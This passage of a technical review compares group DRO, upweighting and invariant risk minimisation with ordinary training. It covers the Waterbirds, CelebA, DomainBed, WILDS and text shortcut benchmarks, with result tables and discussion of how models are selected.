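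With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The adjustment overcorrects if the constant is too large. On Waterbirds, $C = 4$ favoured the small groups so much that performance on the large ones fell.

A noisy group can require a correction in the opposite direction. Suppose one hospital has a faulty scanner, and no model can get the loss on its images below 0.6, while 0.1 is achievable everywhere else. The worst-group loss is then at least 0.6, so the objective does not penalise a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 at the other hospitals. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, warn that group DRO may produce massive losses elsewhere for a small gain on such a group. They subtract a constant $r_g$ from each group's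 loss before taking the maximum. One option is to set $r_g$ to the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when fitted to that group alone, so that the objective compares only the avoidable part of each group's loss.

Słowik and Bottou warn that if a model built for one group alone performs unacceptably on that group, group DRO won't fix the problem, and the developer should first look for better data or a better model. They consider the choice of constants more than a technical matter, because it means deciding which differences in performance between groups are acceptable.

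### Comparison with upweighting

Upweighting is a simpler remedy for rare groups. It gives every group the same total weight throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by drawing examples from each group equally often. On average, each waterbird on land then counts about 21 times as much as in ERM. They searched over weight penalties and training lengths for each method, and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives test accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets for the worst group.

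| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Average accuracy (ERM / upweighting / group DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) | 97.0% / 95.1% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) | 94.9% / 92.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) | 82.8% / 81.2% / 81.4% |

Group DRO beat tuned ERM by 28, 41 and 11 points, which is strong evidence that it works on these datasets when group labels are available. The evidence that it beats upweighting is weaker, because upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, and the remaining differences of 3.4 and 5.6 points are at most about twice their statistical uncertainty. Group DRO also had the group adjustment to tune, although Sagawa and colleagues limited that search to one penalty strength per dataset to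 keep the comparison fair.

MultiNLI is the clear case for group DRO. Upweighting did slightly worse than ERM there, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others. The size of the weights alone doesn't explain this, since each example in the rarest group counted about 23 times as much as in ERM, which is close to the figure for Waterbirds and below the 29 for CelebA. Fixed weights based on group size don't account for some groups being easier to fit than others.

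Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender label, using "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses instead, which produced 64 groups. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

Tuning is a more serious practical difficulty. The penalty, the stopping time and $C$ all have to suit the worst group, so the validation data must contain enough examples from that group to measure accuracy on it. Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and other corrections with small validation sets that had the same strong spurious correlation as the training data. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and tuning unreliable. Unlike in the original procedure, they applied group DRO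 to a network that had already learned the shortcut.

### When reweighting can reach the same solution

For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the group DRO solution. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ and two groups whose losses are $\theta^2$ and $2(\theta - 1)^2$. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.67$, with losses of 0.44 and 0.22. Group DRO gives $\theta = 0.59$, where both losses are 0.34. Ordinary training reaches the same point if the first group has a weight of 0.59 and the second 0.41, but we would have to solve the group DRO problem to find those weights.

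The equivalence can fail for non-convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points and one parameter, in which a middle value of the parameter gives a worst-case loss of 0.6. Every weighted average of the two losses is minimised at one of two other values, where the worst-case loss is 1.0.

Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much for neural networks. They prove that a group DRO solution is always a stationary point, where the slope is zero, of some weighted average of the group losses. This is a problem when the point is a peak of the average instead of a valley, which can happen where the losses curve downwards. Such peaks are unlikely in large networks, because measurements during training show a loss surface that is almost flat apart from a few upward-curving directions. The usual group DRO algorithms would not settle on a peak anyway. Słowik and Bottou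 conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm differs little from ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture of the groups.

The MultiNLI result shows only that one set of weights, the inverse of group size, was a bad choice, so it doesn't contradict them. Better weights might have matched group DRO, whose advantage would then be that it finds such weights during training.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

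Group DRO can also use environments as its groups, which makes it a direct alternative to IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that it is then unsuitable when a shortcut's correlation with the label may reverse. At the worst-case solution, no small change to the model can lower all of the highest losses at once. The gradients of those losses must therefore cancel under some set of non-negative weights, so the solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training environments' losses. As a result, the model interpolates between those environments but does not extrapolate beyond them.

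The two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, shows how much depends on the choice of groups. With the squared loss used earlier, the solutions are as follows:

| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Highest loss in a training environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Group DRO, environments as groups | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
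| Group DRO, groups by label and colour | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If the groups are the environments, group DRO puts all the weight on the one where colour is less reliable. Colour is still right 80% of the time there, so the model keeps following it and is right only 10% of the time at test. Its test loss is lower than ERM's but well above the 0.5 from always predicting 0. If the groups are the combinations of label and colour, the same objective selects the shape predictor, because any reliance on colour raises the loss in the groups where colour is wrong. The test environment is a mixture of these groups, so the method only has to interpolate between them.

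Arjovsky's *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* gives a regression example in which extrapolation fails. The shortcut is roughly 10 times the target in one training environment and 20 times in the other, so a model can estimate the target by multiplying the shortcut by a number between about 0.05 and 0.1. However the two training environments are weighted, this model's prediction is between about $-10$ and $-20$ times the true value in a test environment where the shortcut is $-200$ times the target.

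Krueger and colleagues make the same point with trained networks in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They trained networks on Colored MNIST, penalising differences between the environments' losses at increasing strengths. The network with the lowest worst-case training loss, which group DRO would select, was trained with an intermediate penalty and still relied on colour. Stronger penalties raised the training losses but made the network depend more on shape.

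## Does either method beat ordinary training on unseen domains?

The original results for IRM and group DRO came from datasets that the methods' inventors had built or chosen. Studies had also differed in their networks, datasets and tuning, so it was hard to tell how much of a reported gain came from the method itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then tested both methods, along with several others, on seven image datasets under the same conditions. They measured how accurately each method classified images from a domain (or environment) not seen in training.

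Their test suite, DomainBed, contains these datasets:

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often the colour matches the label | 3 | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation of the digit, from 0° to 75° | 6 | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Style (art, cartoon, photo, sketch) | 4 | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Source collection of the photographs | 4 | 10,729 | 5 |
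| Office-Home | Style (art, clip art, product picture, photo) | 4 | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 4 | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Style (six, from photos to quick drawings) | 6 | 586,575 | 345 |

Each domain serves as the test domain once, which makes 31 tasks. For each method and task, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They ran the whole study three times, redoing every random choice each time. The first release, in July 2020, compared nine methods using 45,900 trained networks, and the version published in 2021 compared 14 methods using 58,000. On the five datasets that don't use MNIST digits, every method started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection.

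### Three rules for choosing a model

Somebody still has to choose among the 20 settings. In ordinary machine learning, a developer would use validation data that resemble the test data, but here no such data should be available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for this choice, because every rule makes an assumption about the test domain. They held back 20% of each domain for the purpose and compared three rules:

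- Training-domain validation pools the held-back data from the training domains and selects the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data will be similar to the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation removes one training domain at a time, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one it removed. The setting with the best average is then used to train on all the training domains. This rule assumes that the training and test domains are random draws from one larger population of domains.
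- Oracle selection chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test domain, which a real user would not have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods. They let it measure accuracy on the test domain only once per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training, because repeated measurements can inflate the score. When they tried 100 settings for ERM on PACS instead of 20, its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection but barely changed under training-domain validation, from 85.5% to 85.2%.

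The other two rules can select the wrong model, as Colored MNIST shows. In the original task, a model that follows colour scores about 85% on the pooled validation data and one that follows shape scores 75%, so training-domain validation selects the colour model. Leave-one-domain-out selects it too, because colour is also reliable in whichever training domain is held out. It also leaves only one domain for training, and IRM needs at least two to detect that a correlation has changed.

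Leave-one-domain-out has a different problem when the reversed domain is one of the two used for training. It tends to select settings that produce guesswork, because a model that learns to rely on colour in one training domain gets at most 20% right in the other, while a model that has learned nothing gets 50%. ERM scored 50.0% and 50.1% on these two tasks, compared with 71.7% and 72.9% under training-domain validation.

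### What happens to IRM's lead on Colored MNIST

The table shows average test accuracy in both versions of the study.

| Selection rule | Method | Colored MNIST, first version | Colored MNIST, published | All seven datasets, first version | All seven datasets, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 52.0% | 51.5% | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| | IRM | 51.8% | 52.0% | 66.0% | 65.4% |
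| | Group DRO | 52.0% | 52.1% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 34.2% | 36.7% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| | IRM | 36.3% | 40.3% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| | Group DRO | 32.2% | 36.8% | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| Oracle selection | ERM | 58.5% | 57.8% | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| | IRM | 70.2% | 67.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| | Group DRO | 61.2% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

Averaged across all seven datasets, IRM beat ERM only in the first version's oracle results, where it led by 0.3 points. In the published version's oracle results, it trailed by 1.8 points. The scores may be hard to reproduce exactly. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the released code and random seeds generated different hyperparameters from those used for the published results.

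On Colored MNIST, IRM has a clear lead only under oracle selection. The published scores for the original task, where the colours reverse at test, show this more sharply than the average over three tasks:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 23.1% | 10.2% |
| Oracle selection | 28.7% | 58.5% | 36.8% |

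With training-domain validation, IRM does no better than a model that predicts from colour alone. It reaches 23.1% with leave-one-domain-out validation, but the apparent gain probably comes from a single run that performed near chance. The figure is an average of three runs with a standard error of 10.7 points, which is what two runs near 10% and one near 49% would give.

Some of IRM's networks had therefore largely stopped following colour, but neither of the legitimate rules selected them. The oracle score of 58.5% is still below IRM's original 66.9%, perhaps partly because DomainBed's search was smaller. DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so only about three of every 20 settings exceed 10,000, while the original experiment used about 91,000.

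Adding a training domain with reversed colours makes the problem much easier. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results with a fourth domain added to the three in Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain remained far below the median when colour predicted the label correctly 70% of the time in the new domain, but the gap was much smaller when colour was correct only 20% of the time. For a developer who can collect such data, doing so may be more useful than changing the training objective.

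### The other six datasets

On the remaining datasets, neither method had a convincing advantage. These are the published scores under training-domain validation:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
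| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.3% |

IRM's lead of 1.5 points on Terra Incognita is unreliable, because the standard error of ERM's score is 1.8 points and ERM led by 53.0% to 50.5% under oracle selection. A reliable lead would have been interesting, because the pictures come from the wildlife cameras that Beery and colleagues used to show that networks struggle with new backgrounds.

DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of IRM's 1.2-point deficit in the overall average and 1.1 of group DRO's 1.8-point deficit. Group DRO's poor result may be because DomainNet's styles differ greatly in difficulty, so the hardest style could dominate training, as the images from the faulty scanner would.

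Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule, and that no improvement was statistically significant. Their published table has one exception to the one-point claim. Under leave-one-domain-out, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, averaged 65.0% to ERM's 63.2%. CORAL also had the highest average under the other two rules, but it beat ERM by less than a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either CORAL or ERM to practitioners.

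The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of method did. On the five datasets without digits, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%. Earlier studies had often compared a new method on one network with ERM on another. For example, a method called RSC had the best published result on PACS, 87.8%, compared with DomainBed's 85.5% for ERM. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under their conditions, it scored 85.2%.

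DomainBed tested group DRO less completely than IRM. Its version of group DRO treats whole domains as groups and has no labels for any shortcut, so it cannot give extra weight to the minority examples within a domain. The search also covered weight penalties only up to 0.01, while the strong penalties that helped group DRO on CelebA and Waterbirds were 0.1 and 1. These values may not be exactly comparable, because a penalty's effect depends on the optimiser. Still, the results are little evidence of how group DRO performs with labelled minority groups and strong regularisation, the setting in which it had beaten ERM by wide margins.

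### Naturally occurring shifts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their datasets too. They pointed out that someone who wants to classify cartoons can simply collect and label a few. They suggested more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals or self-driving cars in different cities.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, including tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different years. IRM did not beat ERM on it. Ramé and colleagues cite WILDS and DomainBed together as evidence that IRM could not improve on ERM when researchers restricted the hyperparameter search. Sagawa, a joint lead author of *WILDS*, had also led the work on group DRO, but that method also generally failed to beat ERM when its groups were domains such as hospitals.

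WILDS uses natural shifts, which addresses the objection that cartoons and rotated digits are artificial. But it doesn't settle whether IRM can remove a harmful shortcut, because a natural shift may not reverse any correlation that ERM relies on.

### Most domain changes do not reverse a shortcut

In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST differs from the other six datasets because the link between image and label changes from one domain to the next. In the others, the images look different across domains, but the right label for a given image probably stays the same.

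In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) turned this distinction into a way to measure datasets. They identified two kinds of shift and compared methods on benchmarks dominated by each. In a diversity shift, the test domain contains a new kind of image, such as sketches when the model was trained on photographs. In a correlation shift, the features are familiar but their relation to the label has changed. They found that methods that were strong on one kind of shift had limitations on the other.

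Ramé and colleagues classify Colored MNIST as a correlation shift and the other DomainBed datasets as mostly diversity shifts. This helps to explain IRM's results, since ERM and IRM should converge on the same predictor when only the mix of inputs changes. DomainBed's overall average therefore combines one dataset designed to favour IRM with six on which there is little theoretical reason to expect an advantage.

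A benchmark average can also exaggerate a method's general value. Ramé and colleagues' method, Fishr, averaged 70.8% on DomainBed under oracle selection, compared with 68.7% for ERM. They describe it as the only method that handled both kinds of shift. But Colored MNIST, where Fishr led by 11 points, accounted for about three quarters of the difference. On the other six datasets, its average lead was 0.6 points.

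The distinction is only a partial defence of IRM. Under training-domain validation, IRM also failed on Colored MNIST, where the correlation does shift. If most changes that developers face are diversity shifts, a method that helps only with correlation shifts will seldom be worth its extra tuning. The DomainBed results are good evidence against using IRM by default, but they don't establish much about what it can do when a known shortcut is likely to reverse.

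### When a benchmark cannot reward dropping a shortcut

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data often also have higher accuracy on new domains. When researchers plot one accuracy against the other for many models and the points fall close to a straight line, they call the pattern "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with this pattern is unsuitable for testing whether a method benefits from removing shortcuts.

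Colored MNIST can illustrate why. In the original task, switching from colour to shape lowers accuracy on the training domains by 10 points and raises it at test by 65. If colour were instead right 80% of the time at test, a model using colour would be more accurate on both the training and test domains, and a method that removed the shortcut would lose five points at test. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy would rise and fall together, and ERM would score highest.

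Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a distribution shift can reliably reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Under those conditions, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data should not have a strong positive correlation, but on most leading benchmarks they do. In the later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they describe ERM's frequent first place as an artifact of datasets in which the spurious correlations do not change in harmful ways.

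Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed a similar pattern but interpreted it differently. They suggested that better performance on familiar data was a major reason for ERM's success on new domains. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, they suspected that ImageNet accuracy was the main influence. Both interpretations fit the scores. Improving a model's ordinary accuracy is sensible if the test domains resemble those in which it will be used, but the same scores are misleadingly reassuring if a shortcut's correlation with the label may reverse in use.

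Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, challenge the inference that accuracy on the line means harmful shortcuts are rare in practice and the benchmarks are therefore representative. Their method, OODSelect, searches a test set for examples on which the pattern does not hold. It found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse.

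MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a chest X-ray example in which models with better overall diagnostic performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. Searching through many test examples can produce some such subsets by chance, so it matters that these correspond to recognisable medical conditions. But the finding concerns how ordinary models fail, and doesn't show that IRM or group DRO would do better on those patients.

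The pattern does not hold even for all natural shifts. On Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS, models with the same accuracy on hospitals seen in training can differ widely in accuracy on a new one. Researchers can use such a dataset to distinguish between methods, though the differences may come from something other than a shortcut, such as random variation between training runs.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

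Well-tuned ERM remains the baseline for new methods to beat. Yoshida and Slavakis begin their 2025 paper by acknowledging that IRM's variants often fail to outperform it. In their tests, IRMv1 was far ahead only on the datasets with artificial colour shortcuts.

They found a similar division in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the average mismatch was 57.9 percentage points for ERM and 10.4 for IRMv1. IRMv1 had no such advantage on the diversity shifts. ERM was slightly better calibrated on PACS, with a mismatch of 12.8 points against 14.7, and the two differed by less than a point on VLCS.

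Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a compatible explanation. They expect methods that compare domains or groups to do well when the shortcut is simple and its correlation changes strongly, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. The subtler, more complex changes in DomainBed-style datasets may not meet the conditions for finding invariant features efficiently.

In their experiments, IRM's lead also shrank with a larger sample. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training examples, IRM scored 72.0% on the test domain and ERM 69.0%, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. With 2,000 examples, IRM scored 91.0% and ERM 90.0%, so more data can lead ERM to the right feature without an invariance penalty. A network trained on grayscale digits reached 93.0%, so this version cannot have the original's 25% label noise.

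Pretraining makes it harder to say what an "unseen" domain is. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, which may carry information about the test domain. The risk is greater for models trained on huge collections of web images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that such collections cover so many styles that they may already include the test domains. For example, a model that classifies sketches correctly after fine-tuning on photographs may have seen many sketches during pretraining.

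## Under what conditions does invariant risk minimisation win?

DomainBed and WILDS compared IRM with ERM on whole datasets, where a poor score can have many causes. Several smaller studies built their own data to change one property at a time, such as how much the shortcut varies between environments or how many labels are wrong. IRM won some of these tests by a wide margin and narrowly lost others.

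### How much must the shortcut vary?

*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) used versions of Colored MNIST to test how much a shortcut's link to the label must change between environments for IRM to detect it. In every version, colour matched the label 80% of the time on average in training, but the two training environments ranged from identical to very different. IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM whenever the environments differed at all. It did better than guessing once the difference reached five percentage points, with colour matching the label 77.5% of the time in one environment and 82.5% in the other. With larger differences, its accuracy came close to the 70.6% of a network trained on grayscale digits.

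Adding environments did not help IRMv1 when colour's reliability varied little between them. Choe and colleagues kept that reliability between 70% and 90% and split the same images among more environments. IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments and 68.4% with ten. It also did worse with more classes. With ten digit classes and ten colours, it scored 58.6%, compared with 39.2% for ERM, while a grayscale network still reached 71.9%.

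They also varied the reliability of the core feature, which IRM assumes is constant, by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. IRMv1 scored 70.4% when the flip rates differed by five points, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. When they differed by ten points, equal to the difference for colour, its accuracy fell to about 50%. Beyond that, it increasingly followed colour, as ERM does. In practice, the core feature may only need to be more stable than the shortcut. The exact theory suggests a stricter requirement, since Kamath and colleagues found that far smaller deviations could make linear IRM always output 0.

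### Why label noise favours IRM

When Choe and colleagues removed the 25% label noise from Colored MNIST, ERM scored 92.7% and IRMv1 scored 91.0%, even though they trained IRMv1 for 20 times as many steps as usual. In another test, they kept the noise but made colour less predictive than shape, so that it predicted the label correctly 55% of the time in one environment and 65% in the other. ERM scored 61.6%, while IRMv1 scored 71.6%, the same as a network trained on grayscale images.

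In both tests, shape predicts the training labels better than colour does, so the most accurate rule is to follow the shape. ERM's ten-point deficit in the noisy test therefore needs another explanation. No general rule based on shape and colour could beat 75% training accuracy in that test, but ERM reached 81.5%, so the network must have memorised some of the wrong labels, which may help explain the deficit.

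Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain how memorisation can increase reliance on a shortcut. They analyse a linear classifier with enough parameters to fit every training label, right or wrong. Suppose that there are $n$ examples, that the shortcut agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of them, and that a share $\eta$ of the labels are then flipped at random. A classifier based on the core feature has to memorise the flipped examples. One based on the shortcut has to memorise every example where the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label. The shortcut classifier has more to memorise, by

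$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

examples. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising takes extra weight, so this difference counts against the shortcut. With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the difference is 50 examples if the labels are clean but only 25 if a quarter of them are flipped. If the shortcut is also the easier feature to learn, noise can tip the balance towards it. A larger dataset tips the balance back.

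The IRMv1 penalty makes memorising harder. Qiao and Low show that, for a single example, it multiplies ERM's gradient by a factor that can turn negative as the model grows more confident in the recorded label. By their formula, a penalty weight of 100 makes the factor negative from just above 50% confidence to about 78%, so in that range training pushes the prediction back towards uncertainty. They suspect that only patterns shared by most of the data can overcome this effect. Their calculation simplifies the penalty by treating one example as a whole environment, but their experiments agree with it. After long training on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, ERM and group DRO had memorised the wrong labels, while IRM mostly had not.

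This advantage did not carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low rearranged Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments each, one with twice as many minority examples as the other, and called the results Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds+, no added noise | Waterbirds+, 10% noise | CelebA+, no added noise | CelebA+, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
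| ERM | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 61.7% |

IRM's only lead over ERM, on CelebA+ without added noise, is smaller than the uncertainty in its score. Model selection probably doesn't explain IRM's failure to beat ERM clearly, since Qiao and Low chose models using validation data from the test distribution. They suggest that pretrained networks memorise little because they need few training steps. They also note that the shortcut's reliability differed by less than two percentage points between the environments, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. Choe and colleagues' networks needed a difference of about five points to do better than chance, so the environments may have been too similar.

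### From artificial to natural shortcuts in text

Choe and colleagues built a text version of Colored MNIST from film reviews, with punctuation in place of colour. Most positive sentences ended in a full stop and most negative ones in an exclamation mark, and the pattern was reversed at test. ERM scored 30.4% and IRMv1 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the added punctuation (61.5%). However, they used oracle selection, choosing the settings that maximised the lowest accuracy across three test sets, one of which had the reversed punctuation.

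Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested how far such results extend to realistic text. They used language inference, the same task as in MultiNLI, and made the data more natural in three stages.

They began with "sentences" of one letter, plus an extra letter as the shortcut. With the shortcut reversed, ERM scored 0% and IRM 100%.

Next they fine-tuned BERT on real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, adding an artificial marker to each pair. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM had less room to improve on ERM here because ERM did not rely heavily on the marker. The sentences alone predict the label about 90% of the time, compared with an average of 80% for the marker.

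In the last stage, they used shortcuts already in the data, such as negation words that suggest a contradiction. They trained a deliberately limited model on only the second sentence of each pair, then sorted the pairs by whether its confident predictions were correct. From these they assembled one environment where the prediction was correct 70% of the time and another where it was correct 90% of the time. On pairs where the prediction was wrong, ERM scored 62.6% and IRM 65.1%. On pairs where it was correct, IRM scored six points lower than ERM. Human annotators also disagreed more often about the pairs with wrong predictions, so reliance on the shortcut isn't the only reason for the low scores.

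Dranker and colleagues constructed all their environments by varying the strength of the shortcut. The gains with natural shortcuts were therefore small even though shortcut strength, the property that needs to vary, differed by 20 points between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues describe the study as finding limited benefits when MultiNLI's natural genres served as environments, but it did not use genres as environments.

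Dranker and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the strength of the shortcut and its prevalence, which is the share of examples that contain it. IRM tended to win when all three were high. With natural shortcuts and little data, ERM did better, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy. A developer could spot these runs on ordinary validation data, but would find it harder to predict whether IRM will help. IRM also failed to beat ERM on two separate test sets designed to expose similar shortcuts, so it may protect only against the shortcut that varies between the environments.

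### Three sources of shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut becomes linked to the label. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to convert each text into 768 numbers. They froze this encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top, so ERM and IRM had the same features and trainable parameters.

The three tasks were to predict whether a book review is helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description is for a thriller or a romance. On each, they created three kinds of shortcut:

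- For a label-generated shortcut, they inserted a word linked to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
- For a common cause, they let a hidden variable influence both the label and the inserted word. The word tracked this variable 99% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
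- For selection bias, they inserted nothing and chose which texts to include. In the film data, for example, most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers short ones.

At test time, they completely reversed the shortcut. The table gives accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
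| Common cause | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM won all nine comparisons, by between 6.9 and 58.1 points. On new texts where the shortcut still worked, it lost all nine, by between 2.2 and 11.7 points.

Grunenwald and colleagues tried penalty weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125 and chose 100 by accuracy on the reversed test data, which is oracle selection again. For label-generated shortcuts and selection bias, this probably made little difference to which method won, since IRM beat ERM at nearly every weight. The common-cause results are less secure, because in the published scores from the same search, ERM beat IRM at every penalty weight and noise level on all three datasets. Those scores contradict both the main results and the paper's statement that every version of IRM consistently did better.

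The search also shows how much of IRM's lead depends on label noise. These are the scores for label-generated shortcuts at the chosen penalty weight, again with ERM first:

| Labels flipped | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% / 67.6% | 80.7% / 73.3% | 51.6% / 68.5% |
| 25% | 6.1% / 67.2% | 30.9% / 80.5% | 7.5% / 73.8% |

Label noise barely changed IRM's scores on book reviews, and its scores on the other two tasks were higher with noise, but ERM's scores fell sharply. With clean labels, ERM beat IRM on news, probably because an article's wording indicates its topic quite reliably, so the shortcut adds little. A book review's helpfulness and a film's genre are harder to predict from the text, so the shortcut remains useful even when the labels are clean.

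### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested IRM on a more realistic shortcut, the link between gender and profession in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies. They made ten tasks, each pairing a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. In training, 99% of the people in one environment and 80% in the other had the typical gender for their profession, but nobody in the test set did. IRM raised average accuracy from ERM's 43.4% to 78.8% and beat ERM on all ten pairs.

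The gains were larger for similar professions (44 points on average) than for dissimilar ones (27 points), because ERM relied more on gender when the professions were hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still worse than guessing. The researchers again flipped 25% of the training labels, this time to make gender more competitive with the text as a predictor. They set the penalty weight to 1,000, ten times the earlier value, and do not report trying other values.

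The results were more mixed for actors' names. In 5% of film reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. Freeman's name appeared only in positive reviews in one training environment and mostly in positive reviews in the other. Sandler's name followed the same pattern in negative reviews. The researchers tested each review in three versions: unaltered, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the misleading name.

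| Accuracy | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 10 | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions together | 73.9% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| Fall from unaltered to misleading version | 18.6 points | 14.6 points | 4.9 points |

The strong penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its overall accuracy below ERM's. Even the 4.9-point figure understates the remaining sensitivity, because it averages a fall of 14.8 points on negative reviews and a rise of 5.1 points on positive ones. The model had become better at recognising positive reviews when they mentioned Adam Sandler, so it was still using his name, but in the opposite direction.

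The best penalty weight depended on how many reviews had a substituted name. A weight of 50 slightly reduced overall accuracy when 5% of reviews did, but raised it from 71.7% to 72.8% when 25% did. This fits Dranker and colleagues' finding that IRM does better when shortcuts are more common.

Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed all their environments, did not fine-tune the language model and did not compare IRM with group DRO. The missing comparison matters most for Bias in Bios, where they built the environments from each person's recorded gender and so already had the group labels that group DRO needs.

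### Batch size and the choice of test environment

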